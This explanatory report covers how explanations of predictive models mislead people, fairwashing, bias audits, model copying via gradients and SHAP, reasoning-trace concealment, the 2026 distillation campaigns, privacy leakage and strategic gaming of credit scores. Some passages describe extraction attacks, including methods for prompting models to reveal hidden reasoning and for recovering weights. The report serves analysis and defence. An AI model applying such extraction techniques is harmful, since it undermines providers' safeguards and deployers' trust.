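*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) varied how much explanation people saw. "Trust junk" is material that makes people trust a model without helping them judge it. The researchers used records of 20,000 law graduates who took the American bar exam and built a model whose only rule is that Black men fail and everyone else passes.

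They recruited 83 people online and divided them into three groups. The first group (28 people) saw a candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note about who developed the model. The second group (27) also saw accuracy statistics. The third group (28) saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. Each person judged whether eight candidates would pass, then rated the model.

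The third group agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, or about one more candidate in eight. Overreliance was 89.3% in the third group and 75.3% in the others. Judging from the test statistics, the display explained about 14% of the variation in agreement and 11% in overreliance, which researchers usually consider medium to large effects. Average trust scores rose from 16.8 in the first group to 20.1 in the second and 25.3 in the third, but only the difference between the first and third was statistically significant.

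The evidence that the extra material made the model look fairer is weaker. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9, and the other two groups rated it at 4.8. This difference was significant (p = .035), but it would not be after a standard correction for four fairness questions. The other three questions showed no significant differences. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the first group mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups, but nobody worked out exactly what the model was using.

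The discriminatory model is 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone will pass would be 94.8% accurate, so a reader who saw both figures would know that the model was worse than having no model. Per 10,000 candidates, the model makes 630 errors and the simpler rule makes 520. The two differ only in how they treat Black men, so the model wrongly fails 110 more Black men than it correctly fails.

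These participants were laypeople, and Correll and colleagues measured their agreement and trust, not whether they thought a law school should adopt the model. A committee with more time might examine the model more closely, but it would probably also see a few examples and a polished dashboard, and it would have the same difficulty if the dashboard left out results by race.

### Why an explanation counts as evidence

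The two studies suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as evidence that a model is good. This shortcut is reasonable in many parts of life, because people who show their working have usually done the work. It also takes much less effort than checking a chart properly. One data scientist in the 2020 study admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool must be showing them for a reason. The same shortcut can lead people to accept a language model's wrong answer when it comes with fluent reasons.

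Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, included the comparison group that the 2020 survey lacked. They gave 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar income model. Four groups had interpretability tools, and a fifth had only ordinary programming tools. The fifth group took an average of 19.7 minutes and got 59% right. The other groups averaged between 3.3 and 4.6 minutes and got 41% to 44% right. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so guessing would score 40% on average.

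The group without the tools was also more cautious about using the model and data in real applications, such as approving loans. The researchers attribute the results to satisficing, or stopping at an understanding that seems good enough. A clear chart lets people reach that point within minutes. Interactive tools were meant to keep people engaged, but they took more effort to use and didn't improve accuracy. The group without the tools also wrote more code and read more documentation, and that work, rather than the absence of charts, may explain the benefit. If so, a company could keep the charts but require reviewers to test the model themselves before seeing them.

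### Did experience protect people?

In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave the model lower deployment ratings. But the team had not planned this analysis, and the relationships between experience and doubt were weak. The strongest correlation, between experience and confidence in the model, was −0.27, so experience accounted for only about 7% of the variation in confidence. One participant with four years' experience looked at the scrambled charts and saw no "red flags".

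The 2024 experiment was less encouraging. Experienced practitioners were slightly less likely to choose a wrong answer that looked right at a glance, but no less likely to settle for a plausible answer in general.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP. The novices tended to treat its charts as the truth, while the experts checked the charts against their own knowledge and often ignored them. The experts still scored no higher, answering 74.2% of ten questions correctly compared with the novices' 80.9%, though with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance. Several experts also blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly told them apart. Experts may therefore reject a good explanation as readily as a bad one, so a company can't rely on seniority alone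 to catch a faulty model.

### Honest misreading and fairwashing

The data scientist who accepted the spike at 38 misread an accurate chart. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* found that even explanations that were true and easy to understand were likely to mislead, because people read more into them than they contained. For example, a chart may correctly show that income matters most to a credit model, and a reader may wrongly conclude that a higher income would have changed a particular refusal.

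Fairwashing means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defined it as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values" and demonstrated it with models trained on real data. A 2026 survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when outsiders can see a model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. In the example from Martens and colleagues, the bank hides every counterfactual that mentions gender, which is fairwashing even though the bank says nothing false.

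Training and better labels can reduce misreading, because the chart contains the right information. They do little against fairwashing, because even a skilled reader who understands the explanation correctly is looking at one chosen to mislead. It can also be hard for an outsider to tell the two problems apart. A salesperson who has never looked at the results by race could show the bar-exam dashboard in good faith. A buyer therefore needs checks that work regardless of the seller's motives.

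Interpretable models make fairwashing harder, but the buyer still has to recalculate real decisions from the published weights to confirm that the model shown is the one in use. The buyer also has to look for inputs that stand in for race or gender, since a list of weights doesn't show which inputs these are.

### Checks that don't depend on the explanation

The simplest check is to compare outcomes between groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the average predictions for two groups:

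gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

For a model that outputs only yes or no, the gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. The bar-exam model passes 0% of Black men and 100% of everyone else, so the gap is 100 percentage points. Anyone who has the predictions and knows each person's group can calculate this gap, whatever explanation comes with the model.

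Whether a check detects discrimination depends on which groups it compares. Suppose 1,000 candidates include 500 men and 500 women, with 30 Black men and 30 Black women among them. The model passes 94% of the men and all the women, a gap of only six points. By race, it passes 50% of Black candidates and 100% of the rest. Only a check that combines race and gender shows that the model rejects every Black man and nobody else.

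A gap in approval rates also doesn't prove discrimination, though a large one is a reason to investigate. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 800 people in the first group and 600 in the second would repay. Its model approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, whichever group they belong to. It approves 740 people in the first group and 580 in the second, a gap of 16 percentage points, even though it treats equally reliable borrowers alike. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, found that 85 participants judging medical models didn't simply equate fairness with equal outcomes either. The absence of a gap doesn't settle the matter, because a model can equalize approval rates by approving unreliable borrowers in one group.

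Comparing error rates between groups would distinguish these cases. A lender could estimate how many of the applicants it refuses would have repaid by approving a small random sample of them, though some of those loans would go bad.

Another check is to test the model on held-out cases, which have known outcomes and weren't used by the developers in training. The tester should compare the model with a very simple rule, such as "everyone passes", and report the results for each group. But held-out cases can share the faults of the training data. The census models were about 90% accurate on their test data despite the false ages, presumably because the test data contained them too. A buyer should therefore use its own recent cases and check some of the records by hand.

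Someone independent should also examine the model itself. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained about 3,000 small models and simulated auditors with different resources. More data and computing power helped auditors measure the gap between groups more than access to the model's internals did, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answers. The models were much simpler than commercial ones, so the exact trade-offs may differ. Providers often refuse access to protect trade secrets, but a buyer can still measure outcomes well as long as it runs the model on its own cases instead of accepting the provider's results.

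Companies could also show the measured bias to the staff who use the model. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 people who decided whether to grant prisoners parole. The advice and the bias charts were simulated. The gap between each person's refusal rates for Black and white prisoners was smallest with the charts, but people also made more decisions in that condition. Small numbers of decisions produce large gaps by chance, as the last column shows for someone who decides every case by tossing a coin:

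| Condition | Decisions per person | Average gap (points) | Gap from coin tosses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| AI advice with bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers wouldn't affect their results. But the gaps by race are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce, so they are poor evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. An earlier study, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), found that explanations made people more influenced by a model's biases, whether or not people noticed those biases. Also disclosing the bias helped people put the explanations in context, but the study didn't find that the combination made decisions fairer.

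## What explanations reveal about a model and its training data

A bank wants explanations detailed enough to check. Its supplier worries that a competitor could use them to copy the model, and the people whose records are in the training data may not want strangers to see those records. The developers of the leading language models have mostly settled this conflict in their own favour by hiding the reasoning their models write before answering.

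### How much one explanation gives away

The invented lender's score shows why explanations help a copier more than outputs do. In general form, the score is

f(x) = w·x + b

where x lists an applicant's inputs, w lists the weights and b is the constant. Here w is (5, −40, −2), for account age, late payments and credit use, and b is 600. Suppose a competitor knows the form of the sum but none of the numbers. An application with zeros throughout scores 600, which is b. Raising one input at a time by 1 gives 605, 560 and 598, and subtracting 600 from each gives the three weights. With d inputs, the competitor needs d + 1 well-chosen queries.

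The competitor can also recover the model from a single explanation. The gradient is how fast the score changes as each input increases, and for a weighted sum it equals w. If the lender returns the gradient with the score, the competitor can find b by subtracting the weighted inputs from the score. For a sum with 1,000 inputs, the competitor needs one score and its gradient instead of 1,001 scores.

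The weights are only slightly harder to recover from SHAP scores. If SHAP treats the inputs as independent, each input's score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The competitor may not know the average, but it cancels out when two applicants are compared. If one has two late payments, the other has none, and their SHAP scores for late payments differ by 80 points, then each late payment lowers the model's output by 40 points.

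*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for simple neural networks. The number of gradients a copier needs depends on the network's size but not on the number of inputs. In the paper's experiments, copying from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying from predictions. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) studied counterfactual explanations, which also help a copier because they lie close to the line between approval and refusal.

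An attacker can copy part of a language model without using explanations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using the token probabilities that the company's interface returned. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. A deployer would also use token probabilities to check a model's confidence, so restricting them makes that check harder for honest customers.

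### Why developers hide the reasoning

A competitor can get most of a model's value without its exact weights. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's abilities by training on the teacher's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from distillation without permission, for which reasoning traces are a prime target. A trace gives the student more to learn from than the answer alone, since the answer to a mathematics problem may be one number but the trace includes the steps, even the mistaken ones.

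OpenAI hid these traces from the start. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1 on 12 September, announced that users would see a model-written summary instead. The company hoped to monitor the raw trace for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. It argued that this required leaving the model free to write anything in the trace, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow its policies. It did not want to show users an unaligned trace. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

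The monitoring argument is a good reason to leave the trace untrained, and the LessWrong critic of Steerling-8B shared the worry behind it. But OpenAI could leave the trace untrained and still show it to a bank that agreed to read unpolished text. Competition better explains withholding it from such a customer. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that developers had to pay for reasoning they couldn't see.

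Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries in 2025. Anthropic's current rules are stricter than OpenAI's were in 2024. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. A different model writes the summaries, and developers using newer models get one only if they ask for it. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning either way. Some models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

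### The campaigns of 2026

Companies had stronger evidence for their fears by 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February with figures for three Chinese developers:

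| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | over 13 million |

They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind completed answers. That reasoning may not match how Claude reached the answer, so an explanation can be worth copying even if it is unfaithful. Hiding the model's real reasoning trace does not prevent this kind of copying.

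In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of its details are doubtful. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. The American developers also have a commercial interest in the accusation. Still, Anthropic traced the campaigns it reported through account and network data, and OpenAI separately reported an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, dates the first activity to early July and says the operators got the models to reproduce protected reasoning without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

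Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their defences now work much better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives a reduction of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers collect, which Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. OpenAI described its defences on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that, in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests can't include methods that nobody has tried yet, and distillers adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that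 model within 24 hours.

OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries. This is good evidence that summaries protect the provider. It also means that summaries leave out something useful to a student model, though an auditor may not need the same information.

### What deployers lose

A bank that reads a summary of a model's reasoning trace is relying on a second model's account of it, and the trace itself may omit what caused the decision. If the trace mentions the deciding factor in 60% of cases, and the summary keeps it in 80% of those, the bank sees it in only 48% of cases. A passing mention of an applicant's religion is the kind of detail a summary might drop.

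Losing the trace matters most when a model works for a long time on its own. O'Shei argues that the trace, though not always reliable, is often the first sign that the work is going wrong, and that without it the work continues unnoticed. Anthropic's documentation describes a partial substitute, short progress updates that some models write between steps for the person watching. But because the model writes these updates for that person, they are less likely than a private trace to include something the person would object to.

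Testing for discrimination is less affected, because a bank can still compare decisions on paired applications using only the model's outputs. A refused applicant can't do that and depends on whatever explanation the bank passes on, and the bank itself may have only a summary.

The defences also create problems for honest developers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, on its newest models, requests fail if a developer has edited the earlier part of a conversation, because distillers used such edits to make Claude print its reasoning. The developer can have the affected reasoning removed instead, but the model may then write much more, which increases the developer's bill. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but customers may have to pay for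 a blocked request. A bank that sends 100,000 requests a month could lose up to 100 of them.

### Private records in explanations

Explanations can expose private information about people as well as companies. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that gradient-based explanations can leak whether a record was in the training data. A model's predictions are often more confident for records it was trained on, so small changes to those records change its output less, which makes the gradient smaller.

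Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) found that counterfactual explanations can also reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. Large language models seem less vulnerable to this kind of inference. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that such attacks barely beat guessing in most settings, partly because these models are trained on enormous amounts of text and on most of it only a few times. For this risk, a bank's small model trained on a few thousand borrowers deserves more concern than a large language model the bank rents.

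When an explanation displays training examples, readers can see the data without having to infer it. The passages that Ley and colleagues show for PRISM come from a collection of web text, so most were already public. But if a bank trained a similar model on its loan files, an explanation that displayed similar cases could show a stranger a previous applicant's bankruptcy. Deleting the name may not help if the applicant was, for example, the only dentist in a small town to go bankrupt. In an earlier version of their paper, Shokri and colleagues reconstructed significant parts of a training set from explanations that displayed training records, and found that minorities and unusual cases were at greater risk.

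PRISM's design could reduce this risk, because each prototype represents the centre of a cluster rather than a single example. A bank could show a description of the cluster and keep the files private. The applicant would then have to trust the description without seeing the cases behind it. The cluster also has to be large. If the bank gives an average income of $4,000 for a cluster of two people, the one who earns $3,000 can work out that the other earns $5,000.

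Hidden reasoning also creates a privacy problem. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of it with each answer, and warns that this copy can contain private information that people inspecting a transcript won't see. A bank could share a transcript that shows no customer details but still contains them in the encrypted reasoning. For this reason, Anthropic lets only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, use it on some newer models.

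### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Protection against copying | Cost in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Query limits | Weak against many accounts | None, but people can check fewer cases |
| Ranges instead of exact numbers | Moderate | Little; explanations are true but less precise |
| Summaries of reasoning | Good, on OpenAI's evidence | The summary may omit the real reason |
| Added noise | Weak without a query limit | Every explanation is slightly wrong |
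| Altered answers for suspected copiers | Unclear; copiers may notice | Severe for anyone wrongly suspected |
| Different detail for different audiences | Depends on vetting | Little for auditors, more for applicants |

Query limits work poorly because copiers can spread their requests across many accounts. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Limits would protect the invented lender even less, because four queries are enough to recover its whole formula.

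Random noise in explanations mainly hurts people who ask only once. Suppose the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 points to the 40-point deduction for a late payment. About a third of applicants would see a figure that is off by more than 20 points, while a competitor who averaged 100 independent answers would reduce the standard deviation to 20 / √100, or 2 points. It would be better to tell applicants that the deduction is between 30 and 50 points, because this is true and asking again reveals nothing more.

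The American agencies recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, and researchers are developing ways to do this to reasoning traces. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for rewriting traces to make them less useful for training and to embed a watermark that could identify a copy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues, 2026) considers whether a copier could detect such changes. Undetectable changes are the worst kind for a deployer, because a bank that the provider wrongly suspected would receive deliberately distorted explanations and have no reason to doubt them. If the provider refused to answer instead, the bank would at least know that something was missing.

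The most promising approach is to give different people different amounts of detail. Martens and colleagues note that detail useful to developers can overwhelm ordinary users, while a simplified version may not satisfy a regulator. The lender could tell an applicant which two factors lowered the score most, show loan officers the points, and let an auditor examine the weights and training records in confidence. The applicant's short version can still be faithful if the lender derives it from the same calculation and the auditor checks this.

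For language models, it is hard to decide who counts as an auditor. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts on a narrow subject, and a discrimination test that submits thousands of nearly identical loan applications fits that description. The provider could exempt approved testers, but Anthropic found that distillers commonly set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups, and it has tightened verification for all of them. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Independent auditors with no corporate backing may find it hardest to prove that an unusual pattern of requests is legitimate.

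## A phone app in Kenya: people who knew the scoring rule changed their behaviour

Telling applicants how a lender scores them makes the score easier to game, so the lender may have to balance explaining the score honestly against keeping it accurate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured how much disclosure reduces accuracy in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, which reports what they believe is the first field test of a scoring rule designed to withstand gaming.

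The researchers recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi and gave them an app that imitates digital credit, in which a lender grants small loans based on how people use their phones. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. People gaming the lending rules was already a problem for these lenders. In 2015, Bloomberg reported that a fraudster had spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

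### Up to $10 a week for looking rich

The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 aspects of phone use, such as how many texts someone sent. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they set weekly challenges and paid people directly. In some weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, so the researchers could see how people normally used their phones. In others, each person earned a small reward for one randomly chosen behaviour. For example, one challenge paid 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

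The last part of the study imitated a lender's decisions. In one challenge, participants read that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if the app guessed that they were a high earner. Other challenges rewarded people for seeming to have other traits, such as being intelligent or married. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the message describing their challenge. The others also saw the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders, which showed what they would earn for any number of calls and texts.

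The weeks with a single reward let the team estimate how costly each behaviour was to change. Their estimates imply that a typical person offered 1 cent for each text, call or contact would change their weekly behaviour by these amounts:

| Behaviour | Weekly increase for 1 cent each |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Calls made | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Different people who send texts | 0.2 |

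Texts were by far the easiest behaviour to change, and people hardly changed their average call length. Gaming the scoring rule was about 9% easier for people who described their technical skills as advanced, and twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

### Why the wrong person can end up ahead

The estimates come from a simple model of what people do when they know the rule. Suppose a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour x, and a person would do x₀ units without any reward. Moving away from x₀ takes effort, and the effort grows with the square of the distance. The person's net gain is

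βx − (c/2)(x − x₀)²

where c measures how costly the behaviour is for that person to change. The first extra call is easy, but each further one is more trouble. The person stops when the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when c(x − x₀) = β. Rearranging gives

x = x₀ + β/c

so the person shifts by β/c. A larger reward increases the shift and a higher cost reduces it.

For example, a rule with β = 2 might score two people, A and B. A normally does 5 units of the behaviour and finds it hard to change (c = 4). B normally does 4 units and finds it easy to change (c = 1).

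| Person | Normal behaviour | Score before | Shift | New behaviour | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 11 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

B's score overtakes A's, although neither has changed in any way that a lender cares about. The rule becomes less accurate because B can game it more easily than A. If both had the same c, their scores would rise equally and the lender could correct for this by subtracting a constant.

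Gaming can even make a rule more accurate if the people it is meant to identify find gaming easier than others do. In one such simulation, in an online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), the standard rule's squared error fell from 24.6 to 20.5 once people responded to it. When the people it was meant to identify found gaming harder than others did, the error rose to 80.1.

### Fitting the rule to behaviour after people respond

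Researchers call this problem strategic classification. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) credits Hardt and colleagues with formalising it in 2016 as a game in which the decision-maker publishes a rule and people then respond. The decision-maker can therefore choose a rule with their response in mind.

A standard method ignores the response. If y is the score that each person ought to get, it chooses a constant α and a weight β to minimise the average of

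(y − α − βx₀)²

The strategy-robust method that Björkegren and colleagues developed replaces normal behaviour with behaviour after people have responded:

[y − α − β(x₀ + β/c)]²

The weight now appears twice, because raising it makes the behaviour count for more and also gives people more reason to distort it.

Suppose A should score 10 and B should score 8. The standard method gives β = 2 and α = 0, which fits their normal behaviour perfectly. Once A and B respond to the rule, they score 11 and 12, for a total squared error of 17. The strategy-robust method gives β = 0.67 and α = 5.72. This fits their normal behaviour less well, with scores of 9.06 and 8.39, but after they respond, A scores 9.17 and B scores 8.83. The total squared error falls to 1.39, and A is ahead again. The scores are still too close, because no weight on this one behaviour can fully separate A from B once they know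 the rule.

A lender doesn't know each new applicant's c, so the actual estimator averages over the range of values in the training group. When a rule uses several behaviours, the estimator also moves weight towards those that are harder to change. For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and subtracted 0.40 for each text sent. The robust rule lowered the weight on calls only slightly, to 0.54, but cut the penalty for texts sent to 0.11. It also replaced texts received with a penalty of 0.12 for evening texts, which are slightly harder to change. By the formula β/c, the penalty on texts sent would lead a typical person to send 11 fewer a week under the standard rule and 3 fewer under the robust one.

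The formula fits people's behaviour fairly well. Responses grew roughly in proportion to the reward, as it predicts, though people seemed to react less to penalties than to payments.

### What disclosure cost

People who saw only the message were bad at guessing the rule. Across all the challenges, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded. The figure was 75.4% for people who saw the formula, although most of the individual changes were too small or variable to rule out chance.

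Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing what each person received with what they should have received given their actual income, intelligence or other characteristic. They squared these differences, averaged them and took the square root:

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%, measured from the standard rule's error when secret. That is the right comparison for a lender that now uses a secret standard rule. Disclosing the robust rule increased its own error by 11%. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gave similar figures for the first two increases, 23% and about 8%.

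When people could see the rules, the robust rules had an error 51 cents lower than the standard ones, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p = .021). For income alone, the gap was 19 cents and could easily be due to chance (p = .495).

The 23% loss is probably larger than it would be for a typical rule. The team chose which characteristics to test partly because the two methods gave clearly different rules for them, and they acknowledge that this favours rules that are sensitive to gaming.

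One of the team's own checks also makes the loss of accuracy from disclosure look uncertain. It excluded participants who had practised by earning rewards earlier for changing the same behaviours that a later rule used. The disclosed robust rules still had a lower error than the disclosed standard ones ($4.11 against $4.68). But the secret standard rules had an error of $5.12, so disclosure appeared to make standard rules more accurate. That estimate has a standard error of 45 cents, so it is very weak evidence that disclosure doesn't reduce accuracy. The advantage of robust rules holds up better in this check than the 23% figure does.

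The phone data were also weak predictors. They explained only about 3% of the differences between people in income and intelligence, so a rule using them has an error about 1.5% smaller than paying everyone the same amount. Disclosing the standard income rule raised its error by about 3.6%. That figure comes from only 165 weekly observations, but if it is right, a lender would have done better to disclose nothing or to ignore phone data. A score based on years of repayment records would be much more accurate before any disclosure.

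### Secrecy, retraining and inputs that are hard to fake

Secrecy is the easiest defence, and in the main comparison both kinds of rule did best when secret. But each rule in the experiment had to stay secret for only a week, whereas the fraudster with the SIM cards had months. Borrowers can also learn a rule from one another, and European law requires lenders to explain some automated decisions. Once a secret rule leaks, the lender is left with a rule that wasn't designed to withstand gaming, and it may not find out until loans go bad. A lender that prefers secrecy could still use a robust rule in case of a leak. The robust rules were about 2% less accurate than the standard ones when people had no reason to distort their behaviour.

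Many companies regularly retrain their models on recent data, but this can fail. Suppose the lender retrains after A and B have responded. It sees A at 5.5 and B at 6, and knows that A is the better borrower, so it concludes that the behaviour is a bad sign and gives it a weight of −4. A and B respond by cutting back to 4 and 0. The behaviour now looks like a good sign again, and retraining gives it a weight of +0.5. Each new rule fits the latest data perfectly, but those data go out of date when people respond to the rule.

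Björkegren and colleagues found the same swings in a simulation they designed to show how badly a standard rule can do. The rule's squared error was 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,490, the next round returned it to about 4,200, and the error was still swinging after 1,000 rounds. When they trained on the data from all past rounds together, the error eventually settled at 7.2, close to the robust rule's 6.9. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. Four rounds might take a lender years, because it has to wait to see who repays.

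A third option is to use only inputs that are hard to fake. The appendix compares this with the robust method, using the estimated costs to predict each rule's error after disclosure:

| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Hardest half of behaviours only | $3.602 | $4.991 |
| Hardest quarter only | $3.615 | $4.999 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.591 | $4.975 |
| Strategy-robust, with costs from a survey | $3.644 | $4.989 |

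Björkegren and colleagues point out that the robust rule does best in both columns, but its lead is only a cent or two. For income, dropping the easier half of the behaviours achieves 96% of the robust rule's improvement. For intelligence, none of the alternatives makes much difference. The simulation also assumes that people respond exactly as the robust method expects, which gives that method an advantage it may not have in practice.

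A lender that can't run an experiment for months could still get rough estimates of the costs by asking people. The costs in the last row come from 171 people, mostly American online workers, who guessed how much Kenyans would change their phone use if paid. Their guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30), but the income rule based on them still achieved about four-fifths of the full improvement.

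However, an input may be hard to fake only until someone thinks of a trick. The experiment found average call length almost impossible to change, yet one survey respondent suggested phoning a friend and leaving the line open all day. Inputs that are hard to fake can also be hard to explain. For example, the day-to-day variation in someone's number of evening texts is difficult to manipulate partly because few people know what theirs is. If a lender published a rule based on such inputs, most applicants would learn very little from it.

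### When a higher score is good news

So far, every response to a rule has counted as a loss for the lender. The Kenyan participants could only game the rule, because sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. In the 2020 version of the study, the researchers note that their model leaves out cases such as a student who "games" an exam by studying and so learns the subject.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) calls such a response "improvement" because, unlike gaming, it also changes the quality that the decision-maker cares about. The same change in an input can be gaming or improvement. The invented lender's applicant could bring credit use down to 30% by getting a higher card limit or by paying off $1,500, but only the payment would also reduce the debt.

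According to the same paper, earlier work showed that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving takes less effort than every way of gaming the rule. Asking for a higher limit takes only a phone call, so a lender that rewards low credit use will mostly encourage applicants to ask for higher limits. If it scored debt as a share of income instead, a higher limit would not improve the score, but paying off $1,500 still would. Applicants might then overstate their incomes, but the lender can ask for payslips.

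Ghani came across the same problem while building predictive models with school districts and police departments. School officials didn't want teachers to see a model that predicted which pupils would fail to graduate, because teachers might inflate maths grades to make their classes look less at risk. Police departments complained about warning systems that flag officers for repeated uses of force within 90 days. An officer close to the limit could be careful for ten days, until the older incidents dropped out of the count.

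Ghani, like Rudin, would keep such models transparent and choose inputs that people can improve only by doing the right thing. Inflating grades is clearly gaming, but the officer's case is less clear, since ten careful days are good for the public even if the officer then goes back to old habits. If past incidents counted for gradually less, instead of being dropped all at once, the officer would have no reason to wait for a particular date.

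To tell improvement from gaming, a lender has to find out whether changing the input changes repayment. People with low credit use repay more often, but this may only be because careful people tend both to use less credit and to repay. To test whether lowering credit use improves repayment, the lender could offer a randomly chosen group of borrowers help with paying down their cards, and later compare their repayments with those of a group that got no offer. If credit use fell and repayment didn't improve, the lender would have little reason to reward lower credit use.

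A lender can also watch what happens to repayment after it publishes a rule. Suppose it used to approve 1,000 applicants in a period, and 90% of them repaid. After disclosure, another 200 reach the cut-off. If they have really improved, about 90% of them should repay as well. If they have only gamed the score, and 60% of them repay as they would have before, the overall rate falls to

(900 + 120) / 1,200 = 85%

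A recession could cause the same fall, so the lender should show the rule to some applicants before others and compare the two groups over the same months.

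## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the law makes a deployer explain

A lender in the European Union can't always keep its scoring rule secret, even if secrecy is the best defence against gaming. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. A 2025 case about an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month clarified how much a company has to tell them.

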